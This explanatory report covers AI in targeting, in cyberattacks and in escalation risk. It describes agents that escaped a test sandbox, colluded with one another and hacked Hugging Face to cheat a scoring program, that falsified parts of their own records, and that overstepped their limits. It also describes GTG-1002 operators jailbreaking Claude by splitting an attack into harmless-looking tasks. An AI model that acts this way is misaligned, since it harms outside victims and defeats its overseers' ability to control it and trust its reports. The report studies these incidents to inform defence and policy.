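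Poor image recognition is a weaker explanation, because the school was a fixed building with known coordinates and the missiles hit the place the planners had chosen. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. Those figures are a good reason not to rely on Maven alone to identify targets such as tanks in bad weather.

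### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target list. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that AI was not the main problem.

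They make a strong case about where the error began but a weaker one about what AI would have done. A program that can search the internet will identify a school only if someone has told it to search and it can match the result to the right building. Maven was in use before the strike, and there is no report that it flagged a problem.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blame old intelligence, but add that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven. Those staff expected the program to flag stale or inconsistent information, though the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

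Both sides could be right. Maven may have worked exactly as the contract required while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Software can cause harm this way even when it works correctly, because people stop doing checks that they think it does for them.

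Cooper has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No published evidence contradicts him or suggests that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. His statement does not show whether the people who approved the target had the time or information to reject it.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. Senior commanders received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to a summary of CNN's report by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency". If so, the commanders had the right information and overrode it.

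This does not fit easily with the account of officers waiting for Maven to flag old data, although junior planners may have been waiting for an alert while their superiors dismissed a general warning. A better automatic check would help officers who did not know the data were old, but it would do little to stop commanders who knew and were in a hurry.

AI probably contributed mainly by speeding up planning. It let Centcom prepare a far larger opening attack than its staff could have checked by older methods, and it may have made some staff less careful. Neither effect is proven for this target, and the school could have been on a target list made entirely by hand.

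### Seven minutes for each target

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Simple arithmetic shows how that volume affects the review of targets. Every figure here except the 1,000 is illustrative, because nobody has published the share of outdated records or the number of reviewers.

Suppose 1 percent of the records are so out of date that the target is wrong. Then 10 out of 1,000 targets would be wrong. If planners could prepare only 100 targets a day, one a day would be wrong. Faster planning therefore increases the number of mistakes even if the AI adds none.

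If ten people divide the list and each work a 12-hour shift, they have 7,200 minutes in total, or about 7 minutes for each target. In that time a reviewer can confirm that the coordinates match the file. Checking whether the file is still accurate takes longer, because the reviewer has to get a recent image, compare it with an old one and search for other uses of the building.

| Time for the review | Minutes per target, with ten reviewers |
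|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 |
| 3 days | 22 |
| 2 weeks | 101 |

Sources disagree about which row is closest to the truth. The senators write that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Officials cited by Bloomberg say that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, The New Indian Express reports. But the database entry had been wrong for years, and analysts could have checked it long before anyone knew the date of the attack.

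Commanders had a military reason to hurry, because a large first strike can destroy missiles before the enemy fires them. Two people told the Post that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Preventing retaliation justifies speed against a missile launcher that may move within the hour, but it is a poor reason to rush the review of a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade.

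### Experiments on trusting a machine

If Centcom staff expected Maven to catch errors, as claimed, their reliance on it resembles a well-studied form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not pointed it out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention, and the others had only the gauges.

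When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so the aid had made its users worse at noticing events it didn't report. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

Students in a laboratory have less training than targeting officers and much less at stake. But the students could see the correct reading on the same screen, while an officer reviewing Minab would have had to look for the evidence elsewhere.

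*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a test closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and how the researchers described the AI system also affected the answers.

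This suggests that a short introduction to a system like Maven could leave officers more confident in it without making them better at judging it. However, the participants were members of the public working alone. A targeting staff has lawyers, specialists and a chain of command, who may correct one person's bias, or spread it if everyone assumes someone else has checked.

The Minab officials have not said how many Centcom staff trusted Maven too much, or whether any of them handled the school's file. The experiments make their explanation plausible but cannot confirm it.

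### How a wrong target could widen a war

The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, without modern AI, and killed citizens of China, another nuclear power. On the night of 7 May, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

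George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. Intelligence officers had the intended target's street address, but they located it with a method too imprecise for aiming bombs and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still showed the embassy at its old address, which it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted the location and phoned colleagues beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

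Crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing for days, and China suspended military contacts and human rights talks. President Clinton apologised, and the United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. China did not enter the war. It had no forces fighting in Yugoslavia, and its leaders had strong economic reasons to repair relations with Washington.

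Beijing never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Chinese officials found it hard to believe that a country with such accurate weapons could have used such poor information. A mistaken strike by AI-assisted forces would raise the same suspicion, probably more strongly, because governments advertise these systems as able to see and understand everything on a battlefield.

According to Mehr News Agency, Iran's armed forces chief, Major General Ali Abdollahi, said that the Americans knew where the Minab school was and that children were inside, and he vowed revenge. The US government has not tried to persuade Iran otherwise. It has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump at first suggested that Iran itself might have hit the school.

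Iran and the United States were already at war, so Minab could not start one between them. A mistaken strike could widen the war, though, if it killed a third country's soldiers or diplomats. If there are ten mistaken strikes in a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting such people, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. These numbers are also illustrative. The victims' government would then have to decide whether the attack was deliberate, perhaps while its own forces were close to the fighting.

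### Changes since Minab

Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to remove the target from the list. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

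These checks could let reviewers spend more time on the targets most likely to be wrong. In the illustrative list of 1,000 targets with 10 wrong entries, if the software flagged nine of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the correct ones, it would flag about 59 targets. If the ten reviewers spent their whole day on those, they would have about two hours for each instead of seven minutes. One wrong target would still go unreviewed, and reviewers would have to resist assuming that an unflagged target was correct.

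The benefit of such a check depends on what data the software can read. A check that used only the main target database would have found a consistent record of a naval facility at Minab. To catch the error, it would have needed the analyst's 2019 note, recent satellite images or public information about the school. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. Linking them, and requiring someone to act on notes like the analyst's, would address the original fault more directly than adding another layer of AI.

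If CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored the flags they had, more flags would not have helped either. A stricter design would hold back any target whose intelligence was older than a set limit until a named officer had rechecked that intelligence. Commanders in a hurry would dislike this and would need an exception for urgent threats. They could still bypass the rule, but it would be clear who had done so.

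Other changes have increased the demands on reviewers. Military Times reports that in March the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme and pushed for all the services to adopt it by September. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Maven, has complained that targeting declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for the work even in 2017. If software produces more targets, the military will need more targeting specialists unless commanders accept less checking.

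In October, Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, but there is no report that Hegseth has restored the teams he cut. The House and Senate defence bills contain provisions to force the release of the Minab report. Until it is released, legislators cannot tell whether the new checks in Maven address the failures the investigators found.

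## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and cyberattacks that adapt to defences

Hackers used Claude for espionage months before American officers used it to prepare strikes on Iran. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed somebody using Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run software, to break into computer networks. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It published the case in November. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored.

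### What GTG-1002 did

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. It mapped the victims' networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by splitting the job into small tasks that each looked harmless.

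The human decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. People could still have had considerable control despite their small share of the work, because they made the choices a victim's government would care about most, but they spent little time checking Claude's work.

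Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their records for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also had to correct its public summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

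Anthropic also does not explain in its report how it linked the group to the Chinese state. It estimated Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of activity, but it can see only what happens in Claude. If the operators also did a lot of work with other tools, the estimate is too high. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security programs, which critics took as a sign that little was new. Anthropic concluded instead that attackers no longer need to invent much if a model can run ordinary tools for them.

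The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described, because the company had little reason to invent a case in which its own product helped spies. However, Anthropic also used the report to urge defenders to use AI, which it sells. The percentage and the attribution depend on the company's own account.

### Three levels of adaptation

In an adaptive cyberattack, the software changes its code or its next step in response to what it observes the defence doing. People often use "adaptive" for much simpler behaviour too, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

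The simplest form of adaptation is code that changes its appearance. Antivirus programs rely partly on recognising previously seen code. Since around 1990, virus writers have made programs that scramble themselves with each copy but still do the same thing. This has been common in real attacks for decades and needs no AI.

A more flexible kind of malware (malicious software) queries a language model while it runs. In June 2025, Google found APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using such a program against Ukraine. The program, PROMPTSTEAL, was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted a language model for commands to gather documents and system information, then ran whatever commands the model returned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live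 operation.

The PROMPTSTEAL requests that Google published were fixed instructions that did not adapt to the Ukrainian defenders' actions. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, came closer to adapting to defences, because one version prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour to avoid antivirus software. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a network. Programs like these also stop working properly if the model's provider cuts them off, a weakness that older malware lacks.

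The most adaptive attacker is an AI agent that changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. If a password fails, it can look for a different account, and if a server is well protected, it can try a neighbouring one. GTG-1002's system did some of this in real networks, adjusting Claude's next tasks to what it had discovered, while people approved the main steps. There is much less public evidence of agents outmanoeuvring a security team that is actively trying to remove them.

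### Real attacks in 2026

Most attackers still seem to use AI as an assistant to speed up their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and a criminal group planned to use it on a large scale.

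Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, while The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says Google stopped it before it started. Errors by the criminals probably also interfered with the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). AI helped the criminals prepare the attack, so this was not an example of an attack adapting to defences.

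The best-documented use of AI agents in real attacks in 2026 involves ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese engineer released in July for testing networks with their owners' permission. It turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several agents, which run on whatever language model the operator connects. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it around the world since at least August. Some gained privileged access in under three hours after first targeting an organisation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

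In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier or software they trust, in this case a cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's downstream customers. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attackers gained access to that many customers, but the figure does not count confirmed breaches.

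The security company CrowdStrike has claimed that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That would be far more than the handful GTG-1002 breached, but nobody can compare the success rates without knowing how many attempts failed. Amazon, which watched ARTEX agents through decoy computers, could not verify the successes the agents reported elsewhere. An attacker's own records are weak evidence if its agents exaggerate their results, as Claude did.

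ARTEX would also be harder to shut down. Anthropic could disrupt GTG-1002 by banning its accounts, but ARTEX users can switch to another model. The FBI found that most of them preferred cheap Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, which had no noticeable guardrails when the user described the job as a security test. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating.

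ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which helps defenders. But the FBI is concerned that an alert may do little good if the intruder finishes before anyone has organised a response.

### Tests on simulated networks

Victims of cyberattacks rarely publish what happened inside their networks, so the clearest measurements come from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

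In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

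| Test published | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

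With only ten runs each, chance could explain a rise from three completions to six. AISI therefore estimates the speed of progress from a larger set of short tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster one. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of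 those, so the task set was becoming too easy to show the limits of what they could do.

The Last Ones is an easy target in other ways. The attacker starts inside the network, where there are no active defenders and few of the security tools a company would normally have. The model also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI could not say from these tests whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

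AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took five hours, and the median was about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

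According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can find a new attack route when the obvious ones are blocked.

But Zero Energy still had no security team to fight back, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

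The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, or avoiding detection, where its predecessor had scored 51 percent. If this holds generally, models have improved greatly at breaking into networks but little at avoiding detection.

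The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He expects openly downloadable models to have comparable skills during 2027.

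### Fifty attempts

Cheap agents let an attacker try many targets, and a small chance of success then adds up. In this illustrative example, an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

If each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance that the whole campaign stays unnoticed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

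The 8 percent figure is discouraging for a spy who wants to read a rival's messages for years. But a saboteur needs to get in only once, so it matters more whether the break-in comes before the first detection. If success and detection are independent, the break-in comes first in almost half of the campaigns.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Whole campaign stays unnoticed | At least one break-in before any detection |
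|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 79% |
| 5% | 8% | 48% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 17% |

Better detection therefore helps a great deal if somebody acts on the first alarm and warns the other targets. In 92 percent of the campaigns in the middle row, a victim discovers an intruder. If that victim is a government in a crisis, it then has to decide what the intruder wanted.

Real attempts are not independent. One victim's warning can lead other targets to block the same intruder, and a model's provider can stop all the attempts at once, as Anthropic did. Agents running on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. But an attacker who learns from one failure may do better at the next target.

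Shared software matters most for catastrophes. Suppose all 50 targets use the same product, and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw in it that opens all of them. The average number of break-ins is still 2.5, as in the first example, but the chance of at least one break-in falls from 92 percent to 5 percent. If the attack works, the attacker breaks into all 50 targets at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

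### Attack and defence

AI models that can find software flaws for intruders can also find them for the software's owners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's Aardvark agent searches code for flaws and proposes repairs, and it has found previously unknown flaws in open-source projects. When AISI tried several models on a replica of its own systems, all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave vetted defenders a less restricted model in August 2026 because ordinary models had refused to help many of them.

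Defenders have advantages over attackers because they can examine their own code and test their own networks without hiding, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, expects AI to leave Britain better protected in the end. But as he explained in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he expects a painful period first, in which AI reveals more flaws than organisations can sort through and fix.

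Installing a patch often takes longer than finding the flaw, because somebody has to test the patch and may have to switch the system off. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so customers who delay may be in more danger than before the release.

Industrial systems are among the slowest to repair. Energy companies still run equipment that was never meant to connect to the internet, and some older machines cannot support modern security controls, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Military equipment has similar problems, because a ship may be at sea for months and new software may need testing alongside its weapons. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*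 (2018) describes a weapon system in which only 1 of 20 previously identified vulnerabilities had been corrected by the next test. That figure is old and covers one system, but it shows that finding flaws faster does not guarantee that they get fixed.

Another answer is to let AI agents defend networks in real time, which the NCSC proposes to do on a national scale. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea, but in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* he warns that the wrong automatic response in a hospital or factory could be as disruptive as the attack. For example, software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines, which is helpful in an office, could be dangerous if it disconnected one that controls the pressure in a boiler.

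For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders where systems are old and neglected, but it may help defenders more where people can install patches quickly. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the expected rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he considers China the state best placed to carry out such an attack.

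### When spying looks like a first strike

An intrusion can be dangerous even if it steals nothing important and breaks nothing. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed this argument in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He starts with military systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attack but also detect conventional missiles and help missile defences intercept them.

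In a conventional war, China or Russia would therefore have an ordinary military reason to interfere with those satellites or the networks that support them. Leaders in Washington might see this as an attempt to blind them before a nuclear attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It resembles Posen's scenario of NATO aircraft destroying Soviet radars, except that the attacker can reach the warning system from another continent.

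Cyber espionage is also hard to distinguish from sabotage, because both begin with breaking into a network. The access that lets an intruder copy data may also let them delete it or add destructive code later. Investigators may need weeks to work out what a piece of malware can do, but in a nuclear crisis they may have only minutes. A government might even break into a rival's warning network to reassure itself that no attack was coming, and so lead the rival to believe it was about to be attacked.

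Nuclear powers already tolerate a great deal of spying. Horne has described sustained Russian attempts to penetrate British military networks, and Britain has not treated them as the start of a nuclear attack. This is sensible in peacetime, when almost every intruder is a spy. Acton is concerned with a conventional war or a grave crisis, when the same intrusion looks much more alarming because leaders already think a nuclear strike is possible. The same expectation made a false missile alarm more believable in 1983.

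Agents like those in ARTEX did not exist when Acton wrote, but they could make the problem worse. An agent told to spy on conventional forces might follow a connection into a network that also carries nuclear warnings, without its operators noticing. If defenders blocked its route and it found another, they could easily mistake its persistence for a determined attempt to disable the system. An agent might also report that it controlled a warning network it had barely entered, giving its own government false confidence.

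Acton wants governments to start by restraining themselves, weighing these risks before they approve an operation. If they used an AI agent, its operators would have to tell it in advance which networks to leave alone. They would need to know which of a rival's networks carry nuclear warnings, and they might not be able to find out without breaking into them.

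## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a cyberattack nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents left the test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. The agents chose this target on their own, whereas people had chosen the victims in the GTG-1002 campaign ten months earlier. OpenAI took more than a week to find out about the break-in.

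### The weekend of 11 July

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking exercises. On 8 July OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on it, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some agents got onto the internet anyway, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

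The main attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and keys to internal systems. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models.

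Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the intruders, reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly describes the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. But the company did not know which model the agents ran on or who owned them, even though it had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions.

The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). At the time, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That activity set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI's staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told the public on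 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The organisations that La Porte and his colleagues studied avoid accidents by investigating near misses like these.

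### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI at first thought so too. METR and Redwood found a different motive in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any exercise by cheating, but they expected the program to check how they had got it.

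They were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version never made that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many of these agents had exercises that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

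Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "potentially outside intended scope". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says one cause of the attack was that agents did not reliably distrust goals that other agents gave them.

The account of the motive has weaknesses. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable to sort through the records. They did not check how much damage the agents had done. The damage figures come from OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose accounts broadly agree.

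### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government websites, including a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agents gained access in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, and that the total is not a count of successful attacks. No court has yet tested the claims. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

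Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta has also reported that its AI systems hacked into systems they weren't supposed to access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Many of those incidents are much milder than a break-in.

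Even rare break-ins add up, though, because companies run some tests on a huge scale and without the safeguards that ordinary users get. If a company launches 20,000 agents and one in a thousand attacks an outsider, that is 20 attacks.

### How serious was it?

A sceptic could say that a company ran a dangerous test badly and the harm was small. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about the technical report, supports part of this. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI tried them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

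California also objects to the term "rogue" AI, but for a different reason. It alleges in its complaint that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

One of the METR investigators was more pessimistic, calling the attack "a major warning shot" in the blog Planned Obsolescence and saying it might be the last such warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The July attack is weak evidence for that forecast, which concerns systems that do not exist yet.

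The damage was small, as the sceptics say, largely because the agents were looking for information about a test. The access they gained could have been just as useful to a saboteur. A government that found hundreds of coordinated intruders in its network would have to react before it knew what they were trying to do.

### Finding out who did it

Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack and on whose orders. Investigators usually start with technical evidence from the victim's machines, such as the attackers' code, the addresses they connected from and the hours they worked. Attackers can fake much of this evidence. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

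AI agents leave fewer clues about their owners than human attackers do. They can work through the night, so their hours don't reveal a time zone, and agents with different owners may use the same model and public tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used other people's accounts on four outside services and relayed traffic through one of them (OpenAI, 2026), so that part of the trail led to bystanders.

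Intelligence evidence comes from spying on the suspect. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea only 25 days after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the New York Times later reported that American spies had already hacked into North Korean networks. Governments seldom publish such evidence, so others have to decide whether to trust them, and several security experts did not believe the FBI.

Political evidence, which concerns motive and timing, is available immediately, so it can dominate the first hours after an attack, but it can be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. About three weeks passed before investigators searched the homes of two teenagers in California, whose mentor was an 18-year-old Israeli.

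In the Hugging Face attack, the answer came from the company that owned the attackers. A company in a rival state might have kept quiet, by choice or on its government's orders.

Even a confession doesn't settle whether someone ordered the attack. To show that nobody did, OpenAI could point to the agents' recorded reasoning. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined. These were small, obvious experiments by agents trying to hide their cheating. They don't cast much doubt on METR's conclusions, but a hostile government would probably think they do.

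### Nine days

The table compares the Hugging Face attack with what a government might do if the same thing happened to it in a crisis. The right-hand column is illustrative.

| Time since the break-in | Hugging Face, July 2026 | A government in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Agents run commands on its servers | Cuts off networks, briefs its leaders |
| Day 2 | Agents spread to more systems | Could hit back at the suspect's networks or put forces on alert |
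| Day 5 | Hugging Face goes public, source unknown | Could be dealing with the suspect's reply |
| Day 6 | OpenAI writes as a worried customer | |
| Day 9 | OpenAI identifies its own agents | Learns that it hit back at the wrong party |

In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the access two to four months after it happened. It could not overreact before it knew, but a government that discovers an old intrusion during a new crisis may take it for preparation for an attack. It would then have to convince itself that months of access to its systems had no hostile purpose.

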